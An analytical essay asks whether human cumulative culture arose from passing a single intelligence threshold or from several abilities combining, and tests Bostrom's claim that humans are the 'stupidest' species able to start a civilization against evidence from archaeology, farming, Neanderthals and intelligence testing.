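# Does one intelligence threshold explain human cultural dominance, or do many abilities have to combine?

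## What has to be explained, and the two models

Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that people improve over generations until it exceeds what any individual could invent alone. Boats, medicine and mathematics all grew this way. Many other animals also learn from one another, but no other species has built up technology or knowledge on anything like the human scale. There are two broad explanations. One is that our ancestors passed a critical level on a single scale of intelligence, and cumulative culture followed. The other is that several distinct abilities, and perhaps social conditions such as contact between groups, all had to be good enough at the same time.

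### The size of the difference

The plainest measure of human dominance is geographic range. Humans now occupy a wider range than any other land species, and they spread across the globe within the last 60,000 years (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich 2011, *The cultural niche*). Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, estimated how unusual this is. He compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals and calculated how a lineage's range grows with its age, number of species and spread of body sizes. According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026), humans cover about 51 million square miles, and a typical mammal lineage would need roughly 88 million years of diversification to cover as much. Humans did it in about 300,000 years. Such a lineage would also have split into about 2,200 species, according to Scientific American's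 *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*; the grey wolf, the species with the next-widest range, covers half as much land as humans.

Perreault attributes the difference to culture. But his calculation measures a gap between humans and other mammals, and any other trait unique to humans could have contributed to it. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that the cause might be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination of them.

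The range is puzzling because human populations, unlike polar bears and camels, do not each have their own inborn equipment. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reproduce a passage in which Boyd and Richerson describe what the !Kung San need to know to live in the Kalahari: which plants are edible and when, where to find water, how to track game, and how to make bows and arrow poison. The Inuit need an entirely different body of knowledge for the Arctic, and the Ache another for the forests of Paraguay, yet all three peoples have the same kind of brain. *The cultural niche* accepts that humans may be smarter than other creatures but argues that nobody is nearly smart enough to acquire alone all the information needed to survive in even one of these habitats.

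### Culture, cumulative culture and take-off

Biologists use "culture" to mean whatever individuals learn from others. Meerkat pups, for instance, learned from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced. The habit spread but didn't change after that. The arrow poison of the !Kung is cumulative culture, because it belongs to a set of techniques that people built up step by step and that no single hunter could have devised.

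Mesoudi and Thornton set a lower minimum for "cumulative" culture: an individual changes its behaviour, others learn the change, performance improves, and the cycle repeats. Homing pigeons meet it. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, a pigeon learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and repeated this for five "generations". The chains ended with shorter routes than those of lone birds or unchanging pairs. But this improvement has to stop once the route is a straight line.

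Take-off is the point from which a population's culture keeps growing instead of levelling off. The pigeons never reach it. In a possible human example, Hallett, Leonardi, Cerasoni and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, mapped dated African archaeological sites against past climates. They found that people began to use a much wider set of habitats, from forests to deserts, from about 70,000 years ago. The University of Cambridge's release on the study describes the expansion as self-reinforcing, as one would expect of a take-off. But habitat is an indirect sign of accumulated knowledge, and the cause may be older than the date at which its effects appear in the archaeological record.

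### What an IQ score measures, and the case of Koko

The single-axis explanation needs a scale on which species have positions. IQ looks like the obvious candidate, and it is the wrong one.

Early testers computed IQ by dividing a child's estimated mental age, meaning the age at which the average child does equally well, by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. Modern testers instead compare a person's raw score with the scores of a large sample of people of the same age, and rescale the result so that the sample has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Either way, the score shows how a person compares with a human reference group. An IQ of 85 on a modern test means doing better than about 16 per cent of one's age group. A five-year-old and a forty-year-old can both score 100, though the adult can do far more. A person with an IQ of 120 does not have a fifth more of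 something than a person with 100, because IQ, unlike length, has no zero or unit that is the same for everybody.

The gorilla Koko (1971–2018) shows why this matters. The psychologist Francine Patterson raised her, taught her signs adapted from American Sign Language, and gave her children's intelligence tests. Patterson and Linden report in *The Education of Koko* (1981) that she consistently scored between 70 and 90. Patterson and Gordon give her average as 80.3 in *The Case for the Personhood of Gorillas* (1993).

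Taken at face value, that figure would put gorillas within the human range. About one person in eleven scores below 80, and such people talk, learn skills from others and pass them on. No critical level of intelligence could then separate the two species, so one animal's score would refute the single-axis model.

This does not follow from the arithmetic. In January 1976 Koko was 54 months old and had a mental age of 46 months, so her IQ was 46/54 × 100, or 85. That score compares a growing gorilla with growing children at one age, but the level a species finally reaches depends on when growth stops. If an ape's mental age grew 85 per cent as fast as a child's until the ape was six and then stopped, its IQ would be 85 at four. At sixteen its mental age would still be 5.1 years, and its IQ would be 32. If its mental age had kept growing at the same rate, its IQ would still be 85 at sixteen.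 Koko's results are compatible with either course, since the series that Patterson reports ends in May 1977, when Koko was five. Patterson and Linden themselves call a direct comparison with a human infant "specious", because the two species mature at different rates. Patterson and Gordon are less careful. They list Stanford-Binet scores of 85 to 95 in describing Koko at twenty, although the Stanford-Binet results in their own table come from when she was between three and a half and four and a half.

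Apes can do well on infant tests because the tests depend heavily on motor control, which apes gain early. The chimpanzee Viki did better than a control group of human infants until eighteen months and kept level with them until about age three. An orangutan reportedly scored about 200 on an infant test, but nobody concludes from this that orangutans are exceptionally intelligent.

The scores also have smaller problems. One item asks children to point to where they would shelter from rain. Koko chose a tree over a house, which is wrong under the answer key but sensible for a gorilla. Patterson's own team gave the tests, sometimes more than once, and by her account Koko often spoiled them on purpose. These problems bias the score in different directions by unknown amounts. The average also hides a very uneven performance. At four and a half, Koko beat the average six-year-old at telling same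 from different and at spotting flaws in drawings, but she was distinctly worse than children her age at mazes and puzzles, and generally worse when she had to answer in words. The tests suggest that a young gorilla can match a child on some tasks, but they don't establish where gorillas stand as a species.

### *g* within a species, *G* across species

Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a statistical factor, *g*. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* states that *g* usually accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation in task performance, and cites reports of a *g* factor in primates, mice and dogs as well as in humans. But *g* describes how individuals in a sample differ from one another, and *General intelligence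 disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* stresses that it is a feature of the population sampled.

To place species on a single scale, one has to take each species' average score on each test and check whether species that do well on one test also do well on the rest. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) call the factor that summarises these correlations *G* in *The evolution of general intelligence*. Neither factor implies the other, as an invented example shows. Three species take two tests, one of memory and one of copying, and each bracket holds one animal's memory score followed by its copying score.

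| | Species P | Species Q | Species R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***g* without *G*:** individuals | (2, 8) (3, 9) (4, 10) | (5, 5) (6, 6) (7, 7) | (8, 2) (9, 3) (10, 4) |
| Species average | (3, 9) | (6, 6) | (9, 3) |
| ***G* without *g*:** individuals | (1, 3) (2, 2) (3, 1) | (4, 6) (5, 5) (6, 4) | (7, 9) (8, 8) (9, 7) |
| Species average | (2, 2) | (5, 5) | (8, 8) |

In the upper half, animals with better memories are better copiers within each species, a correlation of +1. Across the species averages the correlation is −1, so the species with the best memory is the worst at copying. The signs are reversed in the lower half, where the species rank in the same order on both abilities, from P to R, but within each species the animals with better memories are worse copiers. Pooling all nine animals gives a correlation of −0.8 in the upper half and +0.8 in the lower, in both cases the opposite sign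 to the correlation within each species.

Real data raise the same kind of difficulty. Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species*, note that the evidence for a general factor becomes ambiguous when researchers mix the individual and species levels. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, question whether species should be ranked by cognitive ability at all. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, look for *g* in the differences between individual cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Finding it would not show that tamarins, chimpanzees and humans belong on a single scale.

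### The two models

On the single-axis model every species has a position *x* on one scale of intelligence, and there is a critical value *c*:

> culture takes off if *x* > *c*, and otherwise levels off.

The value *c* is a threshold, a level of a cause at which a small increase produces a large change in the effect. A species just below *c* may be almost as intelligent as one just above it and still have a very different history.

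In the multi-axis model, a species has a position on each of several axes, written as a vector (*x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*ₖ). The axes might include memory, copying accuracy and planning, and some writers would add features of the group, such as its size or its contacts with neighbours. Andrea Manica, commenting on the African study in The New York Times (2025), credits "a ramping up of social networks" for the wider range of habitats. People could have become better connected without becoming individually cleverer.

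A list of entries settles nothing until one adds a rule for combining them. On a conjunctive rule every ability must pass its own threshold:

> culture takes off if *x*₁ > *c*₁ and *x*₂ > *c*₂ and ... and *x*ₖ > *c*ₖ.

On a compensatory rule strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

> culture takes off if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ... + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ > *c*.

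The averages in the upper half of the table show how the choice affects which of P, Q and R take off. P has (3, 9), Q has (6, 6) and R has (9, 3), so each totals 12. Only Q takes off if take-off requires more than 5 on each test, but all three do if it requires a total above 11.

The two models differ in whether the relevant abilities rise and fall together across species. In the single-axis model they do, so a species' position on the scale is enough to predict roughly how it will do on each ability. In the multi-axis model the abilities can vary separately. This difference remains even though any rule that turns the list of abilities into a verdict can be restated as a single number that passes a critical value exactly when the rule is satisfied. For the conjunctive rule, that number could be the smallest margin by which a species clears any of its thresholds, with zero as the critical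 value. Such a number is built from the abilities after the fact, so it doesn't show that they vary together. *G* therefore matters to the dispute, while *g* by itself does not. If *G* accounted for nearly all the differences between species, their vectors would lie close to a line and the multi-axis model would reduce, for practical purposes, to the single-axis one.

### One axis or many, gradual or sudden

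Writers often confuse how many axes there are with whether the effect comes gradually or suddenly. The formulas above all have thresholds, but either model could work without them, so there are four possibilities.

| | Gradual effect | Sudden effect |
|---|---|---|
| **One axis** | More intelligence always brings somewhat more culture, and humans lead because they have much more intelligence. | Culture levels off in every species below *c* and keeps growing in any species above it. |
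| **Several axes** | Each improvement in copying, planning or cooperation adds its own share. | Improvements achieve little until the last missing requirement is in place, and then culture takes off. |

The familiar story of bigger brains and more computing power, which Boyd and colleagues describe in order to argue against it, usually has one axis and a gradual effect. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) proposes a stepwise route from an ape-like way of life to that of hunter-gatherers, with many components, including division of labour, cooperation with unrelated people and frequent movement between camps. A model with several axes and a gradual effect would fit that account well. *Identifying early modern human ecological niche expansions and associated cultural dynamics* (d'Errico, Banks and colleagues, 2017) reports that typically human cultural traits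 emerged at different times, in different places and in different human lineages. This would also fit such a model, although a scattered record could also come from populations that met some requirements of a conjunctive rule and lacked others.

"Sudden" here describes how the effect responds to the cause, not how many years it takes. A stock of knowledge that grows by one part in ten thousand per generation has taken off, because it never levels off, but it needs about 7,000 generations to double, which at 25 years each is more than 170,000 years. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich remark in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of creatures with no cultural learning at all. This counts against the expectation that a threshold would leave an immediate mark in the archaeological record, but it does not rule out a threshold.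 Conversely, a burst of new tools could come from a rapid change in the cause even if the effect responds smoothly to it.

The more common mistake is to infer a single axis of ability from a sudden jump in culture. Under the conjunctive rule with a threshold of 5 on each test, culture levels off in a species that averages 9 for memory and 4.9 for copying, but takes off if the copying average rises to 5.1. An observer who saw only that change would attribute the takeoff to copying alone, yet the same improvement would not cause a takeoff in a species with a memory score of 3.

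## The argument that humans barely passed a single threshold

The most familiar version of the single-axis model comes from Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls humans probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He adds that we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we are best suited to it. A shorter version that circulates in online debate is that if a less intelligent creature could have taken off, take-off would have come sooner.

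### The premises

Bostrom's sentence states a conclusion. To reach it, one needs something like the following premises.

1. *One scale.* Every species, including each of our extinct ancestors, has a position on a single scale of intelligence.
2. *Minimum.* A species below some level *c* on that scale never starts a civilization.
3. *Slow climb.* Evolution raises a species' level slowly.
4. *Prompt start.* Once a species passes *c*, civilization follows soon.

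If all four hold, a species that has just started a civilization has had little time to rise above *c*, so it must still be close to *c*.

"Slowly" and "soon" only have meaning relative to each other. Suppose a lineage has been rising at a steady rate for *T* years and passed the threshold, *c*, *d* years ago. Its surplus over *c* is *d*/*T* of its total rise. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago. If the rise took that long and they passed *c* 70,000 years ago, the surplus is 1 per cent of the total rise. If the rise took only 200,000 years, the surplus is 35 per cent.

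The remark about getting there first explains why no cleverer species holds our position. If several lineages are becoming more intelligent, the first to pass *c* will probably be only just above it when it starts to spread, and its spread keeps the others out of the niche.

### What happens if a premise fails

Without a minimum level of intelligence for starting a civilization, there is no sharp line between species that are "capable" of it and species that are not. Suppose that intelligence only changes a species' chance of starting a civilization in any given year. A species with a one-in-a-million chance each year would take a million years on average, and a species with a tenth of that chance might still succeed with luck. There would be a stupidest species likely to succeed in the time available, but no level of intelligence below which success was impossible.

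The argument depends on both the slow climb and the prompt start. If one large mutation carried our ancestors past *c*, it could have carried them far past it. If the start was delayed after they passed *c* because something else was still missing, their intelligence could have kept rising in the meantime.

Evolution can be slow and civilization prompt even if intelligence is not a single scale. In the earlier example, the invented species' culture takes off when its copying score rises from 4.9 to 5.1, just past the required 5, but its memory score of 9 is far higher than it needs to be. A species with 5.1 on both would also take off. The first species therefore barely passed, but it is not the stupidest species that could have passed. Bostrom's wording depends on a single scale, while the weaker claim that humans only just qualified does not.

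The last requirement to be met could be physical rather than mental. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews the fossils and tools of the hominins, the group that includes humans and every species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. Hand-axes appear about 1.75 million years ago. Using one requires holding a heavy stone firmly against the palm and fingers, and a small projection on one of the palm bones keeps the joint from giving way. Key suggests that hand-axes may have become possible only after this projection evolved, but allows that the use of heavy tools may have come first and favoured hands that could bear the load. The oldest hand bone with the projection is 1.42 million years old, so the fossils don't establish which came first. If the projection was the last requirement to be met, anyone who inferred a rise in intelligence from the appearance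 of hand-axes would be wrong about the cause.

### Brains, tools and farming in order

The premises about speed can be checked against dates. The last column of the table below shows what share of the time since the split from chimpanzees came after each event. If humans had passed the threshold at that date, and their level had risen steadily since the split, this share would also be their surplus today.

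| Event | Years ago (approximate) | Share of the time since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the ancestors of chimpanzees | 7,000,000 | 100% |
| Oldest known flaked stone tools | 3,300,000 | 47% |
| Tools too complex for one person to invent alone | 600,000 | 8.6% |
| Brains of modern size | 300,000 | 4.3% |
| Much wider range of habitats in Africa | 70,000 | 1% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 0.2% |
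| Industry | 250 | 0.004% |

The increase in human brain size can't be given a single date. According to Key, brains grew both within hominin species and from one species to the next, at rates that differed between species. Features of brain shape like our own appear in the Middle Pleistocene (about 774,000 to 129,000 years ago). Skulls about 300,000 years old from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco held brains as large as those of people today, though longer and lower.

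The date for complex tools comes from Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*. Perreault, an archaeologist, also made the calculation about geographic range. The two researchers counted the separate steps needed to make a stone tool. They analyzed 62 sequences of steps from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. To estimate how many steps a toolmaker can manage without cumulative culture, they looked at the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the efforts of people who had never worked stone before, and flakes struck at random. These took between one and six steps.

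Until 1.8 million years ago, hominin tools took two to four steps to make, well within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven, which barely exceeds it. After that, they took 5 to 18, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives a blade from Finland as the most complex example from that last period. It took 19 steps to make and is only about 10,000 years old. The period therefore covers both the first tools to exceed the baseline and some made after farming had begun elsewhere. According to the same article, by about 300,000 years ago hominins had technology twice as complex as the tools chimpanzees use to crack nuts. That is a clear increase, but much smaller than the jump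 from 7 steps to 18 would suggest.

The date may also be too late. Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures could be older than 600,000 years and have left no trace. Some archaeologists place the beginning of cumulative culture at the first widespread stone flaking, about 2.6 million years ago. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* disputes this date because individuals could have worked out the basic techniques for themselves. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* considers how hard various tools are to learn and puts the earliest cumulative culture between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, which agrees better with Paige and Perreault. By then people were fixing stone points to wooden handles with adhesive, a technique that is very hard to learn just by watching.

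Whether these dates support the claim that humans barely passed the threshold depends on how long the level took to rise. If it rose steadily for 7 million years, even a crossing 600,000 years ago leaves a surplus of less than 9 per cent. But brains stayed close to the size of a chimpanzee's for the first several million years after the split, and most of the growth came in the last 2 million or so. If the level rose steadily over 2 million years instead, the surplus is 30 per cent for a crossing 600,000 years ago and 15 per cent for one 300,000 years ago, and it would be a stretch to say that humans "barely" passed in either case.

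Culture may also have sped up the climb in intelligence. Key describes a loop in which better tools bring better food, better food supports a larger brain, and a larger brain makes still better tools possible. Each cycle makes people more dependent on what they learn from others, so natural selection favours good learners more strongly. The loop would have begun before cumulative culture did, but cumulative culture would have supplied many more tools and skills to learn. Intelligence could then rise faster after a species crossed the threshold than before, whereas the argument relies on the climb staying slow after that point.

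### Why farming began when it did

If "technological civilization" means cities, writing and metalwork, then farming marks its start better than stone tools do. If humans crossed the threshold when farming began, they would have passed it with almost no surplus. But farming began more than once, which is a problem for treating it as the moment of crossing.

People in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to western Iran, were growing wheat, barley and lentils soon after 12,000 years ago. People in Mexico were growing squash by about 10,000 years ago and maize about a thousand years later. The land bridge between Siberia and Alaska had flooded by then, so people in Mexico cannot have learned farming from the Fertile Crescent. Archaeologists recognise at least ten separate origins of farming, including others in China, New Guinea, the Andes and the Sahel. Most fall within about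 7,000 years of one another, after people everywhere had hunted and gathered for tens of thousands of years.

So many separate populations are unlikely to have independently evolved the necessary intelligence at nearly the same time. If ten populations had each reached the required level at an independent, random date in the last 50,000 years, the chance that all ten dates would fall within 7,000 years of each other is about one in 5.5 million. But the dates needn't be independent, because living peoples share ancestors. If those ancestors had already passed the threshold, every population inherited the ability, and their similar levels of intelligence are no coincidence. In that case, the start of farming cannot mark when humans passed the threshold, and something else must have determined when farming began.

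Climate is the obvious candidate, and Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) make the case for it in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* During the last ice age the climate was dry and changed sharply, sometimes within decades. The air also held nearly a third less carbon dioxide than it did afterwards, which slowed plant growth. A community that depended on a few crops would have faced repeated crop failures, and would not have had the many stable generations it takes to develop farming. About 11,700 years ago the climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier, which made farming possible in many places at once. Farming also became hard to avoid in the long run, because farmers can feed more people on the same land and so tend to displace neighbours who do not farm. Local plants, animals and geography would still have made the change quicker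 in some regions than in others, which fits the spread of dates.

This explains when farming began without assuming any change in intelligence, and it also weakens the premise of a prompt start. In the earlier essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) proposes that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops. But people with brains of modern size lived for almost 300,000 years without farming, so brain size cannot have been the only limit for most of our species' history.

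A defender of the threshold can accept all this and reply that an ice age is short compared with the evolution of a species. The last one ran from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, which is only 1.5 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees, or 5 per cent of the last 2 million years. Even if only the cold held people back throughout that period, their intelligence had little time to rise. The climate explanation would therefore put the crossing about 100,000 years earlier and change Bostrom's claim very little.

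### The previous warm period

The reply works only if people were unable to farm before the ice age began. The warm period before it lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, longer than the present one has so far. *Homo sapiens* already existed, and some groups had reached what is now Israel, close to where wild wheat and barley grow. Nobody has found any sign that they farmed. After the last ice age, people in that region took at most a couple of thousand years of warm climate to start farming, so 15,000 years should have been enough if farming required only a favourable climate.

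One explanation is that these people were slightly less intelligent than we are and that another 100,000 years of evolution made up the difference, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument. But genetics gives a reason to doubt this. The deepest division among living people, between the ancestors of the Khoe-San of southern Africa and everyone else, began more than 200,000 years ago by most estimates. People on both sides of it can learn to farm, do mathematics and build machines. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the abilities this requires. Another is that useful genes spread from one branch to the other, which could have happened because the two later interbred.

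Another explanation is that these people had the ability to farm but lacked the knowledge. People on the shore of the Sea of Galilee were gathering and grinding wild cereals 23,000 years ago, more than 10,000 years before anyone depended on crops. When the climate warmed, their descendants, the farmers of the Fertile Crescent, already had grindstones, ways of preparing seeds and a detailed knowledge of wild grasses. Nothing suggests that people had comparable techniques 120,000 years ago. If cumulative culture grows slowly at first, we would expect a long gap between gaining an ability and using it to farm. Small populations may have slowed that growth further.

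Chance also played a part. By 12,000 years ago *Homo sapiens* had settled every continent except Antarctica, and many more groups were in a position to try farming. Archaeologists would also find it almost impossible to detect a few small gardens abandoned 120,000 years ago.

I would not rule out a small biological difference, but the absence of farming in the previous warm period is weak evidence for one. A lack of knowledge would explain that absence equally well, and fits better with the abilities that all living peoples share.

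### Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*

Neanderthals are a problem for the view that only *Homo sapiens* crossed the threshold. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 430,000 years ago, and their brains were at least as large as ours, often above 1,400 cubic centimetres. According to Scientific American, their tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, well above anything in the baseline. Some were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* was making at the time. These included Levallois points, which the maker produced by shaping a block of stone so that a later blow would split off a point of the intended form.

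Excavations at Üçağızlı II Cave in southern Turkey suggest that the two species were even more alike. Neanderthals used the cave from about 77,000 to 59,000 years ago, and modern humans from then until about 47,000 years ago. Archaeology Magazine's *Modern Humans and Neanderthals May Have Shared Culture* (2026) reports that both used the same tool technologies and hunted and gathered in similar ways. A shared toolkit does not prove that each species could have invented it. According to Live Science's *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* (2026), the excavators leave open where and when the shared practices arose, and whether interbreeding played a part. Still, a species that borrowed such techniques would have to learn them well enough to keep them going for generations.

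Hawks points out in *Did Levallois tools make Neanderthals human?* that the Denisovans, the Neanderthals' relatives in Asia, also used the Levallois method. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of all three species already had cumulative culture, which is consistent with the date of 600,000 years ago. In that case, *Homo sapiens* inherited the ability, as its relatives did, and was not the first to have it.

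The single-axis model can explain why only one of these species went on to build cities if Neanderthals were slightly below a further threshold, but brain size and stone tools provide no independent evidence that they were. Neanderthals also disappeared about 40,000 years ago, long before the climate became suitable for farming. They had lived through the previous warm period without farming, but so had *Homo sapiens*. We therefore cannot tell from their fate whether they lacked the ability to farm or only the opportunity.

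*Homo floresiensis* raises the opposite problem. It was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago. Its brain measured only about 400 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the size of ours and about the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet it regularly made sharp stone flakes, which wild chimpanzees do not do on purpose. A ranking by brain size would put the two species almost level, even though one had a skill that the other lacks. Perhaps the internal organisation of the brain matters more than its volume, or perhaps the hands made the difference. In either case, brain size would be a poor guide to what a species can do.

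However, the species does not refute a threshold for cumulative culture. Its tools were simple, and toolmakers on Flores had used much the same methods for hundreds of thousands of years. If individuals can work out basic flaking for themselves, a species below the threshold could have made such tools.

The ancestry of *Homo floresiensis* may be a greater difficulty for the argument. Many researchers think the species descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large, and shrank on an island where food was scarce. Others trace it to an earlier hominin that already had a small brain. If the first group is right, evolution can halve brain size when a large brain uses more energy than it helps obtain. The slow rise toward the threshold would then be something that happened in our own lineage, not a general tendency that would eventually carry any clever species across it.

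### Cumulative culture, farming or industry

"Starting a technological civilization" could refer to any of three beginnings, and the argument fares differently for each.

The argument fails for industry. Factories and steam power spread from Britain about 250 years ago, or ten generations. Countries that had no part in inventing them industrialised within a lifetime or two. Evolution cannot have raised the intelligence of one population after another that quickly. People before the steam engine lacked the accumulated science, capital and institutions, which their descendants acquired without evolving greater intelligence.

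The evidence on farming gives the argument little support. Climate explains when farming began, and people could have failed to farm in the previous warm period because they lacked the knowledge. Farming presumably requires some minimum level of intelligence, since chimpanzees have never farmed, but the date it began does not show that humans were close to that minimum.

The single-threshold argument survives only if the threshold is the one for cumulative culture, because crossing it would have had the quickest visible effect. Once hominins could improve on what they had learned from one another, their tools could surpass what one inventor could make within a few thousand years. That is too short a time to measure so far in the past, so the hominins of about 600,000 years ago were probably close to the minimum for cumulative culture. Such tools show that knowledge had accumulated, but they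 don't show that take-off had begun and that knowledge would keep accumulating without limit. With only 62 sequences spread over 3.3 million years, a rise to a higher plateau would be hard to tell from the start of continuous growth.

The part of the argument that survives is also about our ancestors. People today are the product of another 600,000 years of evolution, much of which favored better learners, so they may be well above the level at which cumulative culture began. The dates cannot show whether minds far above ours would make a second jump of the same kind.

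The dates also don't show which ability hominins had only just acquired. It may have been general intelligence, but language is an equally good candidate. Mesoudi told Scientific American that the new date might mean that complex technology requires language, or that the two evolved together. Key also links the two, but notes a tension between brain anatomy, which suggests that language began to develop earlier, with *Homo erectus*, and the tools, which suggest that its complex forms arose later. If grammar was the last necessary ability to develop, our ancestors could have been close to the minimum in language and far above it in everything else.

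## Why test scores correlate within a species

The best-known evidence that intelligence is a single quantity is the positive manifold, the pattern Spearman observed in which people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Few psychologists doubt the pattern, and Burkart and colleagues credit its wide acceptance to an analysis of more than 460 data sets. Psychologists disagree about its cause. A single quantity that helped on every test would make the scores correlate, but so would at least three mechanisms that involve no such quantity.

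### How factor analysis extracts *g*

To measure *g*, researchers give the same tests to many people and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. In the simplest method, they then find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between people. The 40 per cent usually quoted for *g* in humans is this sum's share of the total variance. Part of the remainder belongs to group factors, which link similar tests, such as vocabulary tests, and the rest is specific to single tests.

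A simple case shows what such a percentage means. Suppose there are *k* tests, each with a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at *r*. The best sum then gives all the tests equal weight, and its share of the total variance is

> (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

Ten tests that correlate at 1/3 therefore give 40 per cent. But three unrelated tests give 33 per cent, because each one accounts for a third of the total. In a small sample, chance correlations raise the share further. So a large percentage can mean very little when a study has few tests or few animals.

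Spearman's model treats each score as *g* multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus something specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If the model is right, then for any four tests, the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4 equals the correlation of tests 1 and 4 times that of tests 2 and 3. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, both products are 0.168. Real test batteries break this rule, and most psychologists now place *g* above several group factors instead of using it alone.

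Positive correlations between test scores don't imply a single cause. In *The Fundamental Intuition*, published in Cato Unbound, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer makes this point with two unrelated abilities. Suppose one test weights the first ability three times as heavily as the second, and another does the reverse. If people vary equally in both abilities, the scores correlate at 0.6, even though the abilities themselves are uncorrelated. Factor analysis will still return a largest factor. Turkheimer compares it to a line of longitude, which is useful for locating things but isn't a physical feature of the Earth.

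Jensen (1986) defends the *g* factor on the ground that quite different sets of tests yield highly correlated versions of it, provided that each set is large and varied. This is a good reason to think *g* is more than an accident of test choice, but it doesn't establish what *g* is.

### A common cause or a shared pool

Spearman thought the common cause was a kind of mental energy that differs between people. Later candidates include the speed of information processing, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time), brain size and the efficiency of neurons. All have some connection with test scores, but van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, note that researchers have not agreed on any of them as the single cause. Scores on *g* are heritable and predict school achievement, job performance and health. These findings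 make *g* useful, but a sum of many separate causes could be just as heritable and predictive.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a common cause. In his sampling theory, the mind contains a large number *N* of small processes, and each test draws on some of them. People differ in how well each process works, independently of the others. If every process has a variance of 1 and a score is the sum of the processes used, the correlation between two tests follows in three steps.

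1. One test draws at random on a fraction *p*₁ of the processes and the other on a fraction *p*₂. Their scores have variances of *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N*.
2. A given process has a chance of *p*₁*p*₂ of serving both tests, so the tests share about *p*₁*p*₂*N* processes. Only these make the scores vary together, which gives a covariance of *p*₁*p*₂*N*.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances: *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂).

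If two tests each use 40 of 100 processes, picked at random, they will share about 16, and their scores will correlate at 16/40, or 0.4, even though nobody in this example has a general ability. The correlations also pass Spearman's check. If *p* is the proportion of processes a test uses, two tests correlate at √(*p*₁*p*₂), which equals √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, just as if each test had a loading of √*p* on a common factor. Sampling can also explain Jensen's observation, because the total score on a large and varied battery comes close to the sum of all the processes, whichever tests the battery contains.

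Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. If any process can help on any test, Tredoux argues, each process is already a small piece of general ability, and their total is *g*. This is partly a dispute about words. The total can be called *g*, but two people with the same total may share hardly any strengths, and improving one process helps only on the tests that use it. Tredoux is right, however, that the shared pool of processes is a substantial assumption, because verbal and spatial tests would not correlate if they drew on separate sets of processes.

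Correlations alone cannot show whether Spearman's or Thomson's model is correct. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary find in *Measuring mental capacity* that Spearman's model and a modern version of Thomson's are statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the brain very differently. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests looking beyond correlations. If there are fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores can vary in only a few independent directions, whereas a large pool of processes imposes no such limit.

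Other evidence does count against purely random sampling. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections from Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests depend heavily on *g*, though one would expect them to use few processes. Repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, though the tasks look alike, while some apparently unrelated tasks correlate strongly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill, whereas damage to a shared pool of processes should weaken many skills.

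### Executive processes as bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, keep Thomson's idea of shared processes but drop his assumption that each test draws on them at random. They propose that all kinds of tests use executive processes, which direct attention, hold information in mind and suppress distractions. Each test also needs more specific processes, such as those for handling words or shapes. Because many more tests depend on the executive processes than on the specific ones, the executive processes produce correlations between tests that otherwise have little in common.

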